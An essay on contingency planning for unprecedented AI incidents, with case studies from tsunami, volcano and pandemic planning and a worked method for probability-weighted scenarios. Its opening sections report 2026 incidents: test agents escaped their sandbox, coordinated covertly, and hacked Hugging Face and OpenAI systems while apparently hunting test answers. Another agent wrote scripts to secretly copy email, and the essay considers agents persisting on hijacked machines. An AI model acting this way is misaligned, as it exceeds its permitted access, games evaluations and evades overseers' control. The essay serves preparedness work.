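# Contingency planning for unprecedented AI incidents with multiple probability-weighted scenarios

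## Planning for an AI incident that has no precedent

Contingency planning means deciding in advance who will do what if a particular kind of emergency occurs, and with which powers and resources. Hospitals, central banks and electricity companies mostly base their plans on experience. After a flood, for example, they know how high the water came, which roads closed and how long the pumps ran. Planners have no such experience for some AI incidents. No country has had to restore its payment system after an AI system disabled it, and no developer has had to regain control of an AI system that had spread beyond the developer's reach. For such events, planners work from imagined scenarios, usually several, and often assign a probability to each.

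In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations although nobody had told them to. AI agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to pursue a task over many steps with little human supervision. The harm was modest compared with what planners fear most, but planners in late 2026 have real cases to work from, which they lacked in 2025. The difficulty is judging how far those cases apply to incidents unlike them.

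### Basic terms

A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet, such as a river beside a town or an AI agent that holds the password to a bank's payment system. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaches the limits set for it, as when an agent deletes a company's customer records. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but caused much less or none. OpenAI disclosed a near miss on 18 November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an OpenAI agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them.

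Other bodies define these terms differently, which affects how many incidents they count. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts a public monitor in which "incident" refers only to harm that has already happened. OECD (2025) classed expert proposals on AI in nuclear command as a hazard because no harm had occurred, while the break-in described in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) counted as an incident. According to the National Law Review, three US agencies defined a "control incident" in October 2026 as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. Their definition does not mention harm, and it excludes agents that an outsider has tricked, because the agencies treat those as instructed. A thief who uses an AI agent to empty a bank account therefore causes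 an AI incident in the broad sense given above, but not a control incident.

A contingency plan is a decision made in advance about who will do what, with which powers and resources, if a specified kind of event occurs. A hospital's plan for a power cut, for example, specifies who starts the generator, which wards get electricity first and who may cancel operations. A scenario describes a chain of events from cause to harm in enough detail to show what a response would need. The topic "AI attacks the grid" becomes a scenario when the writer adds that an AI agent at a regional grid operator shuts down three substations on a winter evening, and that the staff cannot tell whether it will do so again.

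A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how likely an event is within a stated period. If a river flooded in 20 of the last 100 years, a planner might estimate the chance of a flood next year at 0.2. When an event has no precedent, its probability is someone's judgment, and forming that judgment requires different methods.

### How contingency planning differs from its neighbours

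Prevention lowers the chance of an incident, for example by testing a model before release or running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer from which it should not be able to reach anything else. A contingency plan is for when prevention fails. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the safety policies of leading AI developers concentrate on prevention and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response, although even prevention that is 99% reliable is unlikely to guarantee containment. Mengesha grants that prevention still has the higher expected value for the gravest risks, but argues that additional effort would do the most good if it went into building that capacity to respond. The US government's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), also calls for planning that keeps the damage to critical services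 small when AI systems fail.

Planners can prepare for an AI incident without forecasting what will happen and when. The incident only has to be plausible enough, and bad enough, to justify the cost of preparing. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the US government's readiness, takes this approach. It describes three threats (an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons) and examines what the government could detect and do in each case. It presents these scenarios as plausible, not certain, and warns that reality never conforms perfectly to a scenario. Planners still need forecasts when they can't afford every preparation and have to choose among them.

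General resilience is the ability to absorb shocks of any sort, through measures such as spare generators, cash in circulation, and staff who can run a control room by hand. It helps against events that nobody imagined, which no contingency plan can do. But it does not settle who may order a developer to switch off its models at short notice.

Mengesha argues that coordination in older safety regimes, such as the one for nuclear power, developed over decades of practice, but that waiting to learn by doing is too dangerous with AI because the potential severity of incidents is rising and the time to respond is shrinking.

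### Three senses of "unprecedented"

For planning purposes, an event has no precedent if no past event resembles it closely enough to plan from. It can differ from past events in kind, scale or conditions.

An event is new in kind if no recorded event followed the same path from cause to harm. The engineers of the first town below a dam had no record of a dam burst to consult. They knew the strength of the wall, the volume of water and the shape of the valley, and had to work out from these how a burst might unfold, with help from analogies and expert judgment.

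An event is new in scale if it unfolds in a familiar way but is larger than any before it. Planners in a town that has had one metre of floodwater know which streets would flood first if the water reached four metres, but not whether the hospital generator, which stands two metres up, would survive. Small events mislead planners because a response can work well up to some threshold and then fail all at once.

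An event is new in conditions if its path and size are familiar but its surroundings have changed. For example, a town might flood to the same one-metre depth as before, but after moving its telephone exchange into a cellar. The planner would have good evidence about the flood itself but poor evidence about its effects.

This planning only works if planners choose carefully how much detail to use when describing an incident, because enough detail makes every event unprecedented and a label as broad as "computer failure" makes almost none so. A sensible test is whether the difference between the new incident and a past one would change what responders need. If it would not, planners can use the past case.

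### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found an intruder in part of its production systems earlier that week, and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some safeguards and run the agents in an environment meant to keep them away from each other and from the internet. From 8 July they got round both limits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message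 board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. No human had directed it. The investigators, two from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and one from the safety group Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the test would score them. OpenAI, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), put more weight on a search for answers to the test.

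The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production server workers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers. The agents then turned back towards OpenAI's internal networks and gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion, informed Hugging Face and began containment. It told the public on 21 July.

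OpenAI had earlier warning signs. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to similar activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing within days, while its incident response leaders still did not know what the message board meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

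### Other incidents of 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents between July and September that occurred during tests its staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, one model read a user's personal information on a third party's system, and another downloaded data from a real business and deleted records there. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping, and a fourth model published a malicious software package that real systems installed.

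The later disclosures at Meta and Google are less detailed. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article, cites a Reuters review of internal posts at Meta in which employees described more than two dozen unprompted actions by the company's agent Muse, including reading private messages. Meta calls the cases isolated. The article also mentions an unsanctioned attempt, involving Google's Gemini agents, to hack a nonprofit. It describes a near miss as well, in which two agents from the developer xAI tried 31 times in five days to get into applications on a security firm's employee accounts and failed each time.

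The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) that an OpenAI agent got past the controls on Australia's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, though no patient records were found among them. Townsend reported in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (2026) that Spain's data protection agency is investigating a personal data breach that an AI agent allegedly carried out.

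The most alarming account of the autumn is also the least well supported. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, told CNN that AI agents had stolen an unnamed company's data and encrypted its systems within 14 minutes, and that the company noticed only after about four and a half hours. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA, stole data* notes that nobody has independently verified this. A planner could reasonably base a scenario on the account, but not use it as a data point.

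### Three feared events set against the record

Before July 2026, planners had no precedent for AI agents breaking into computer systems without being told to. Human intrusions were common, but Hugging Face called its own case different from anything it had handled before. Another such intrusion would now be new only in its scale and conditions. *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, in IBTimes UK, quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No incident so far comes near that. The conditions may matter more than the scale. In July, the agents depended on test runs that OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. Responders could not do this if the agents ran on hijacked machines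 or were built on a model that anyone can download, and OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable abilities soon.

In another scenario, an AI system takes down payments or electricity for several days. Long outages have many precedents, but none of the incidents above includes one caused by an AI system. Planners can learn from ordinary power cuts and bank failures which services fail first and how people cope, and the intrusions of 2026 give some idea of how an agent might get in. Neither source shows how recovery would go, because an ordinary fault stays fixed once engineers repair it, whereas an agent still active in the network could undo their work.

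Responders might not know whether AI caused an outage. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. Investigators and the companies pointed to causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and reported no evidence of malicious activity. But the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, had already repeated on television an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence could be responsible, while adding that he was 98 per cent certain the events were not cyberattacks. A plan for AI-caused outages needs someone who can quickly determine whether AI is the cause.

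An irreversible loss of control is the hardest of the three cases. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts such events into three degrees by severity (how many people they harm, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it begins). A "deviation" does some harm, but less than the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. Judging by the harm disclosed so far, the July attack looks like a deviation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls it a "significant" loss of control because the agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing. The two descriptions are compatible because Russell is considering who was in charge rather than grading the damage,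 as Apollo Research does.

People disagree about whether the July attack differs from the strict case in scale or in kind, and so about whether it is evidence about that case. One of the three investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last, which makes sense only if the attack could be a step towards something much worse. The objection is that OpenAI regained control within days, while the strict case is defined by being unable to regain it. That seems right about recovery, but a graver event could plausibly begin as the July attack did, with agents that slipped their limits, pooled their efforts and went unnoticed by the people who could have stopped them. What happened after shutdown failed would still be new in kind.

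### What a planner can learn from 2026

In the July attack, about six weeks passed between the first sightings of the message board and the intrusion. That left time to act, but the staff who had seen the signs and the leaders who ran the response did not have the same understanding of events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI recognised that its own agents were involved, so a plan that relied on the developer to raise the alarm would have failed at that step. Wijk and colleagues say the attack wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. They could not establish why so many ended at once, so it is unclear whether the response stopped the attack.

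The causes were more mundane than the literature had led planners to expect. In the 2024 loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company under competitive pressure hands its research to a system that comes close to deceiving its overseers and hacking its way out. The actual agents were much less capable and got out while trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Anthropic's four incidents began with a wrongly connected test. The scenario was close on the breakout but wrong about its cause, which gives some support to planning for outcomes rather than around a single cause.

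Nobody can derive a reliable incident rate from the 2026 data. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 reported cases for July alone, nearly double the June figure, in a summary that the monitor marks as AI-generated. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, counted 11.3 a day in the thirty days to 7 August, or about 340 in total, which is consistent with the OECD figure. But the security firm Manifold lists only 59 public incidents for the fifteen months from July 2025 to September 2026, or about four a month, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Observatory behind the OECD figure includes systems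 that lied or ignored instructions, while Manifold counts harmful actions that the operator did not intend. Part of any rise may also come from people looking harder after July.

The published details are also incomplete. Manifold found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of its cases and the exact model and version in 12%. Even for the best-documented incident, OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed date from 7 July or later. The account of the warning signs in May and June therefore relies largely on what OpenAI has said. A period without incidents would not be strong evidence of safety either. Apollo Research argues that assurance about advanced systems has to come in advance and cannot rest on an absence of incidents, because each change in a system's abilities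 or permissions brings a new risk.

Some incidents from 2026 are not yet public. In Manifold's list, the median delay between an agent's first action and the company's disclosure is 70 days. If that holds, more than half of the incidents that began in November and that companies eventually disclose will not become public until 2027.

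## Planning from a single reference event

The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented AI incident so far, so a planner might reasonably build a plan around it. The planner would work out who could have stopped the agents and when, then give those people the powers and equipment they lacked. The attack would be the plan's reference event, the one past or assumed event that planners design their preparations for. Planners for tsunamis, eruptions and pandemics have worked this way for decades, and real disasters have tested some of their plans.

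### Fitting a plan to one event

Planners first choose a reference event, then calculate its physical effects, estimate the damage and decide on measures to match. In a coastal town, the wave height they choose determines how tall the sea wall is, how far the mapped flood zone extends and which buildings can serve as shelters.

Planners may choose the last disaster, the largest on record or a worst case they construct as the reference event. Volcanic hazard maps differ in the type of eruption they are based on. According to Volcanic Hazard Maps' *Scenario Types*, a 2005 map of Dominica used the most likely eruption, a 2011 map of Taal in the Philippines used the worst case, and a 2000 map of Makushin in the United States used specific past eruptions. Mapmakers can also base a map on an eruption of a similar volcano.

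British officials have based their plans on the reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible version of a risk. Planning for something worse than what will probably happen gives them a margin, and they leave out versions they judge too unlikely to justify the expense. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024) lists such scenarios from the national risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019. Once officials have agreed on a scenario, every hospital and local council can prepare for the same emergency.

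Planning from a single event has advantages. One flood map is easy to draw, and residents can practise walking to the same shelter every year. A finance ministry can price a wall of a given height, and a mayor can explain it in a sentence. Combining several events is also technically difficult, and *BET_VH* (Selva, Costa and colleagues, 2010) gives this as a common reason why volcanologists settle for one.

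Even a plan fitted to the wrong event can save many lives. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities inflicted by the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) estimates that 95–97% of people in the areas worst hit by Japan's 2011 tsunami reached safety. In Aceh, Indonesia, the 2004 tsunami killed 11–27%. The paper attributes the difference to what people on the Japanese coast knew. Most interviewees knew which evacuation site to go to, and most residents had taken part in drills at school. A well-publicised forecast of an earthquake off Miyagi prefecture had also encouraged people to strengthen their houses, although nobody has counted how many did.

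### Tsunami maps in north-east Japan

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan set off a tsunami that left about 18,500 people dead or missing. The flood maps for that coast were based on much smaller earthquakes. A government office, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had divided the sea floor along the Japan Trench into segments based on about 400 years of earthquakes, and assumed that each segment would break more or less independently. Iwate and Miyagi prefectures then modelled three earthquakes: two like those of 1896 and 1933, and a hypothetical magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Miyagi. For each point on the coast, they used the highest of the three estimates.

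The maps drew on three earthquakes, but all three reflected the same four centuries, and residents saw a single flood line. Okumura's *Interplate megathrust earthquakes and tsunamis along Japan Trench offshore Northeast Japan* reports that seismologists expected magnitudes of 7.4 to 8.2 from six segments, and that all six broke together in 2011. The magnitude scale is logarithmic, so a 9.0 earthquake like the one in 2011 releases about 16 times as much energy as an 8.2.

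Planners already knew of a larger precedent, the Jogan tsunami, which flooded the plain around what is now Sendai in 869. The Central Disaster Management Council's *Report of the Committee for Technical Investigation on Countermeasures for Earthquakes* (2011) explains why it was missing from the assumptions. Before 2011, the council's committees used computer models to reproduce the shaking and wave heights of past earthquakes. If they could not reproduce an earthquake, they treated it as improbable and disregarded it, even if it had probably happened. They excluded the earthquakes of 869, 1611 and 1677 for this reason. The committees had a practical motive, since engineers need wave heights for their designs. But gaps in a record more than a thousand years old exist because people wrote down so little, so they are not evidence that such waves are rare.

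In the bays of Iwate, the maps showed roughly which land would flood, because steep hills limit how far any wave can go, but they badly underestimated how deep the water would be. Ando and colleagues put the actual waves at two to five times the forecast height in one passage and three to ten times in another. Official estimates of deaths from the assumed earthquakes were between a sixth and a twentieth of the actual toll. At Ryoishi, a fishing harbour in the city of Kamaishi, the wave reached 17.7 metres, compared with 11.6 metres in 1896, according to slides by Kawata, who chaired the council's committee. The 17.7-metre wave killed 43 of the 650 residents.

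It is unclear how many people died outside the mapped flood zones, as Ando and colleagues do not give a count. The forecast and actual flood limits were similar in the bays, so most deaths there probably happened inside the zones. Deaths outside the zones seem more likely on the coastal plains further south, where the water came two to four kilometres inland and recent tsunamis had been low. *An Analysis of Fatality Ratios and the Factors That Affected Human Fatalities* notes that the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 had almost no effect on the Sendai Plain, and that in Ishinomaki many victims died at home because few people evacuated.

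People died following plans that underestimated the tsunami's height. Officials had used the assumed earthquakes to decide where to put shelters. In Rikuzen-Takada, the city office, the stadium and the high school were designated evacuation centres on low ground, and the tsunami destroyed 32 shelters. About 70 people fled into one of the city's buildings, and 11 survived. In Kamaishi, a government office had indicated that the new breakwater would cut a repeat of the 1896 tsunami to 0.6 metres. After the earthquake, the president of an ironworks heard a forecast of three metres, trusted the breakwater and sent his employees home, but the water in the area reached ten metres.

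The flood maps may have given people a false sense of security, as the council suspects, but the council also found that few residents knew them well. The maps probably did more harm through officials' use of them to choose shelter sites. They were also only one cause among several. Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors, 52 of whom explained why they had expected a small wave: 27 mentioned the 1960 tsunami from Chile, 22 earlier warnings and 17 nearby breakwaters. The interviewers spoke only to survivors and say that their sample is too small to represent the whole coast.

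### Japan's two levels

In September 2011, the council recommended that planners prepare differently for two levels of tsunami. Sea walls and breakwaters should be designed to stop relatively frequent tsunamis, protecting lives, property and local industry. For the largest possible tsunami, planners should rely mainly on evacuation, supported by high shelters and rules about where people may build. Hospitals and government offices should be able to keep working.

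The Central Disaster Management Council considered raising the walls to match the largest tsunami but rejected the idea as too expensive and too damaging to the coast. Under the old method, plans largely left out waves that were too expensive to stop. The council now told planners to assume such a wave "without hesitation", even where the facilities to deal with it would be impractical to build. It wanted them to estimate the wave's size from written records and from physical evidence, such as sand that ancient tsunamis left inland. *Preparing for future disasters* (2011), an editorial in The Japan Times, describes the new standard as taking account of the strongest earthquakes, those with a probability of once in a thousand years.

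This reform keeps much of the simplicity of a single reference event, since an engineer still designs a wall for one height. It adds a plan for what people should do when water comes over the wall. But the largest possible tsunami is an estimate, and the council wanted officials to keep reminding residents that a real one could flood land outside the mapped area.

### Ash fall at Campi Flegrei

Campi Flegrei is a densely populated caldera (a broad volcanic basin) beside Naples. Its next eruption could be small or large and could start in many places. Selva and colleagues tested how much the choice of reference eruption matters by comparing ash-fall maps for single eruptions with maps that combined many.

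The researchers divided the caldera into 700 possible vents, each a 500-metre square, and sorted eruptions into four sizes, three of which produce significant ash. For each of those three, they simulated ash fall under 1,000 daily wind patterns drawn at random from 36 years of records. They then counted how often ash reached each of 2,613 areas and how often it exceeded 300 kilograms per square metre. In the combined maps, they weighted each eruption by its estimated probability.

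| Map | Where the eruption starts | Size | Chance that the next eruption fits the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reference eruption | One vent | Small explosive | 0.22% |
| Medium reference eruption | One vent | Medium explosive | 0.12% |
| First combination | The most probable vent | All sizes | 0.48% |
| Second combination | All 700 vents | All sizes | 100% |

Civil protection authorities often plan for a medium reference eruption, which has only about a 1 in 840 chance of matching the next eruption in both vent and size. That figure overstates the problem because the researchers divided the caldera into very small squares, and an eruption from a neighboring square would drop ash on much the same places.

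A map of a single eruption shows high probabilities of ash near its vent and low ones elsewhere. Selva and colleagues combined all the vents and eruption sizes, and found that if an eruption occurs, almost everywhere in the caldera has about a 60% chance of receiving ash and a 20% chance of receiving more than 300 kilograms per square metre. An authority that kept its emergency stores on the side of the caldera away from the reference vent could therefore find them under heavy ash.

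A single reference can also make the hazard look too large. The medium reference eruption put a wider area at risk of heavy ash than the combination of all eruption sizes at the most probable vent, because that combination includes many smaller eruptions. *Single versus multiple scenarios to assess volcanic hazard of calderas* (Costa, Selva and colleagues, 2010) concludes that choosing one reference introduces a significant bias. However, the paper measures that bias against its own weighted model, and no eruption has yet shown whether the model's weights are right. Vent location would also matter less at a volcano that erupts mostly from one central crater.

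### The UK's influenza plan

The UK had prepared for an influenza pandemic, but the one that arrived in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus. The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths* reports the public inquiry's conclusion that officials and scientists had prepared for the "wrong pandemic". According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), the inquiry found that planners had relied too heavily on the single scenario of pandemic influenza and had concentrated on dealing with the disease's impact rather than preventing its spread.

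The weakness of the influenza scenario was the kind of response it suggested, not its severity. Planners who assume that a virus will infect much of the population prepare to treat the sick, bury the dead and keep services running. If they think they might stop it, they also need mass testing, contact tracers, and quarantine rules that people can afford to follow. A country can be well supplied for treating the sick and have very little for stopping the spread, and a larger influenza scenario would only have led it to stock more of the supplies it already had.

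It is hard to say how much of the damage came from the choice of scenario. NHS Providers lists other failings, including a weak connection between risk assessments and plans, and a failure to consider how one emergency sets off another. In its *Report and Recommendations In Brief*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also blames groupthink among advisers. The major exercises the UK held between 2003 and 2018 did not fix the problem. The inquiry's judgment that better preparation would have avoided some of the deaths and economic costs is well informed, but counterfactual.

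In *About this module*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, not only pandemics. The UK Government says it has since made significant changes to its crisis response structures, and it published a Resilience Action Plan in July 2025.

### The argument against a single event

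These cases support an argument with five premises:

1. Nobody knows which event will come next, and the possible events differ in size, place and kind.
2. Which measures save people depends on those differences.
3. Planners who work from one event choose measures that suit it, and other people then rely on those measures.
4. Planners tend to choose an event they can describe in detail, which favours recent and well-recorded events over rare and extreme ones.
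5. Considering more events costs less than the losses it prevents.

The conclusion is that planners should work from several events. Few people would dispute that the future is uncertain or that a shelter's height matters. Because people rely on plans, a badly fitted plan can be worse than an incomplete one. The ironworks president might have kept his staff on high ground if he had never heard of the breakwater's rating. The Japanese committees' treatment of the 869 earthquake is good evidence for the claim about detail, although Campi Flegrei shows that a chosen event can also exaggerate a hazard.

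The claim about cost has the weakest support, since none of the three cases includes cost measurements. Additional scenarios take analysts' time and can leave the public unsure what to do. But a government can plan for an event without paying for full protection against it. Japan's council could add the largest tsunami to its plans because evacuation routes cost much less than higher walls.

A planner gains little from using several events unless they differ in something that would change the response. Planners in Iwate and Miyagi had three earthquakes to work from and still failed, because all three were too small in the same way.

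### Whether a severe event covers the lesser ones

Defenders of the single event can reply that planners chose too mild an event, and that a response that can handle a severe enough one can handle anything smaller. This is true of some measures. A shelter above the 2011 waterline is safe from every lower wave, and a hospital with ten days of fuel can survive a two-day power cut.

The reply holds only if more severe events need more of the same preparations. Tsunamis do not fit that pattern. On the Japanese coast, people learn to run uphill as soon as they feel strong shaking, and this is the most important protection against a tsunami like that of 2011. But some earthquakes, known as tsunami earthquakes, shake the ground weakly and still produce a large wave. The one in 1896 had a magnitude of about 7.2, far below that of 2011, and killed about 22,900 people. Residents had no reason to run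 until they saw or heard the water. In 1933, a strongly felt earthquake sent another tsunami at a similar part of the coast at night, and about 3,100 people died. *An Analysis of Fatality Ratios* puts the share of people killed at up to 80% in 1896 and less than 10% in 1933, and attributes the improvement to the shaking and to memories of the earlier disaster. The two causes are hard to separate. Even so, a plan that relies on shaking as its alarm would fail in a repeat of 1896, however large an earthquake it was designed for. The council therefore asked for special warning and evacuation measures for such events.

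Planners can't always tell which event is the worst. The council pointed out that three large earthquakes along the Nankai Trough, south of Tokyo, could be worse if they struck separately than all at once. If they came minutes or hours apart, their tsunamis could overlap and rise higher. If they came after a longer interval, the later ones could destroy what people had just rebuilt.

AI incidents differ in kind even more than tsunamis do. Suppose a government chooses a severe loss of control as its reference event, and prepares by gaining the power to shut down a developer's data centres within an hour. A shutdown would stop agents that still depended on the developer's computers, as the agents in July did, but not agents running on hijacked machines. It would come too late if a user had already bypassed a model's safeguards and obtained the design of a biological weapon, a threat that calls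 for disease surveillance and vaccines. If banks relied on the same data centres for payments, the shutdown could cause the payment outage that another part of the government was trying to prevent.

Some preparations would help in all of these scenarios. Officials would need to know whom to call at each developer, have a secure way to reach them and know who is in charge. A severe reference event is a reasonable basis for judging how much of this shared capacity to build. Planners cannot use it to identify which other capabilities are missing, because they only discover those gaps by working through an event that requires those capabilities.

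### Hindsight

A fairer objection is that the omitted event looks obvious only because it happened. Before 2011, planners had many uncertain hints about past disasters and could not build for all of them. If the next pandemic had been influenza, a public inquiry might have praised the UK's planning.

Okumura's account partly supports this. Geologists had recently found deposits from the 869 tsunami about three kilometres inland across most of the Sendai plain, but modellers who used them in 2008 estimated a magnitude of only 8.1 to 8.4. A magnitude 8.4 earthquake releases about an eighth of the energy of the 2011 earthquake. Okumura says that knowledge of extreme events in the region was just short of a breakthrough. It would be unfair to blame planners for failing to predict a magnitude 9.0 earthquake.

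Officials could have drawn better maps without predicting the size of the 2011 earthquake. The area that the 869 tsunami flooded closely resembled the area flooded in 2011, so a map based on the deposits would have warned people on the plain even with the magnitude wrong. Japanese officials had already used such evidence in eastern Hokkaido. After geologists found signs of a huge seventeenth-century tsunami there, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion added a magnitude 8.3 earthquake to its 2004 assessment for the region, although the historical record contained only smaller ones. Hindsight is a much better excuse for the error about size than for the rule that excluded earthquakes because nobody could reconstruct them.

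The objection is stronger in the pandemic case, because influenza had caused pandemics before and was a sensible thing to prepare for. But SARS, another coronavirus disease, had spread between countries in 2003, so planners could have imagined a coronavirus pandemic too. The objection doesn't apply to Campi Flegrei, because the researchers compared their maps before any eruption, so no outcome could have misled them.

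AI planners can apply the same test before the outcome is known. They have timelines and thousands of messages from the July attack, but no detailed case of agents that keep running on hijacked machines after their developer has cut them off. If planners leave out the hijacked-machine scenario because they can't reconstruct it, they will be using the same rule that kept the 869 earthquake off Japan's hazard maps.

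## Sets of scenarios weighted by probability

A planner can include both agents on hijacked machines and a repeat of the July attack in a set of scenarios, add others, and weight each by how likely it is. Rare scenarios then count for less but stay in the plan. US officials used an early form of this method in the 1970s to prepare for reactor accidents, when no commercial reactor in the country had yet released a significant amount of radioactivity.

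### Building the set and adding it up

The method has five steps:

1. List the events that could start an incident, and estimate how often each occurs in a year.
2. Draw the ways each one could develop, such as whether the backups survive and how quickly staff notice. The resulting diagram is an event tree.
3. Give each branch a conditional probability, meaning its probability if everything earlier on the path has happened.
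4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, and estimate the harm at the end of it.
5. Add up the paths on which the harm exceeds the level of interest.

Suppose an AI agent at a payment operator mistakenly deletes records about once every 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. The deletion also damages the backups in 20% of cases, and in half of those cases the operator needs more than three days to rebuild the records. If intact backups always allow a quicker repair, the chance that a deletion causes an outage of more than three days is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Such outages then occur 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 times a year, or once every 200 years.

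The probabilities have to be conditional because one cause can produce several failures. Backups at a well-run firm rarely fail, but an agent with permission to delete the records may also have permission to delete the backups. A planner who used the ordinary failure rate for backups would greatly underestimate the probability of the long outage.

With several scenarios, the planner adds their contributions:

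λ(H > h) = Σ λᵢ × P(H > h | Sᵢ)

Here H is the harm, h is the level that worries the planner, and λᵢ is the average number of times a year that scenario Sᵢ starts. P(H > h | Sᵢ) is the probability that the harm exceeds h once Sᵢ has started, and Σ means adding the results for all the scenarios.

The sum is correct only if the scenarios do not overlap and no important scenario is missing. If an incident fits two scenarios, the planner counts it twice. If the planner leaves one out, the true rate is higher than the total.

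### A worked example

Suppose the payment operator considers three scenarios. In the first, one of its own agents deletes records by mistake. In the second, agents break in from outside, as they did at Hugging Face. In the third, agents break in and keep returning from hijacked machines after staff remove them. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Scenario | Yearly rate | Chance of an outage longer than 1 day | Longer than 3 days | Longer than 10 days |
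|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted records | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Break-in from outside | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Agents on hijacked machines | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Total yearly rate of such outages** | | 0.029 | 0.0109 | 0.0021 |
| **Average interval** | | 34 years | 92 years | 476 years |

For an outage of more than three days, the sum is 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0109 a year, or about once in 92 years. Deleted records are by far the most common starting event, but they contribute only 0.005 to the total, so a plan that used them as its only reference event would miss 54% of the long outages. Break-ins are a fifth as common and contribute the same amount.

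The gap widens as outages get longer. Deleted records cause 69% of outages longer than a day but only 24% of those longer than ten days. Agents on hijacked machines cause 29% of outages longer than ten days, although that scenario starts 50 times less often than record deletion.

An exceedance curve plots these totals, with outage length on the horizontal axis and yearly rate on the vertical axis. The curve never rises as length increases, because every outage longer than ten days is also longer than three. If the operator can keep payments going by hand for three days, the curve shows that an outage will outlast that capacity about once in 92 years. With ten days of capacity, the interval would be about 476 years.

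"Once in 92 years" is an average, but officials usually want to know the chance within a particular period. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the exceedance probability over t years is 1 − e^(−λt), or about 10% over ten years in this example. A steady rate is a poor assumption for AI incidents because model abilities and the number of agents in use can change within months. Planners would do better to estimate rates for the coming year and repeat the calculation often.

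### Chance and lack of knowledge

Some of the uncertainty in such a calculation comes from chance, such as the wind direction on the day of a future eruption, and would remain even if planners understood the hazard perfectly. The rest comes from lack of knowledge, which research can reduce. CERG-C's *Probabilistic modelling*, a set of course notes on volcanic hazards, calls the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

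An event tree deals with chance, while a logic tree can help planners deal with a lack of knowledge. The branches of a logic tree are possible answers to a factual question. Only one answer is right, but nobody knows which. The planner gives each answer a weight, makes the weights add up to 1, and repeats the whole calculation for each answer.

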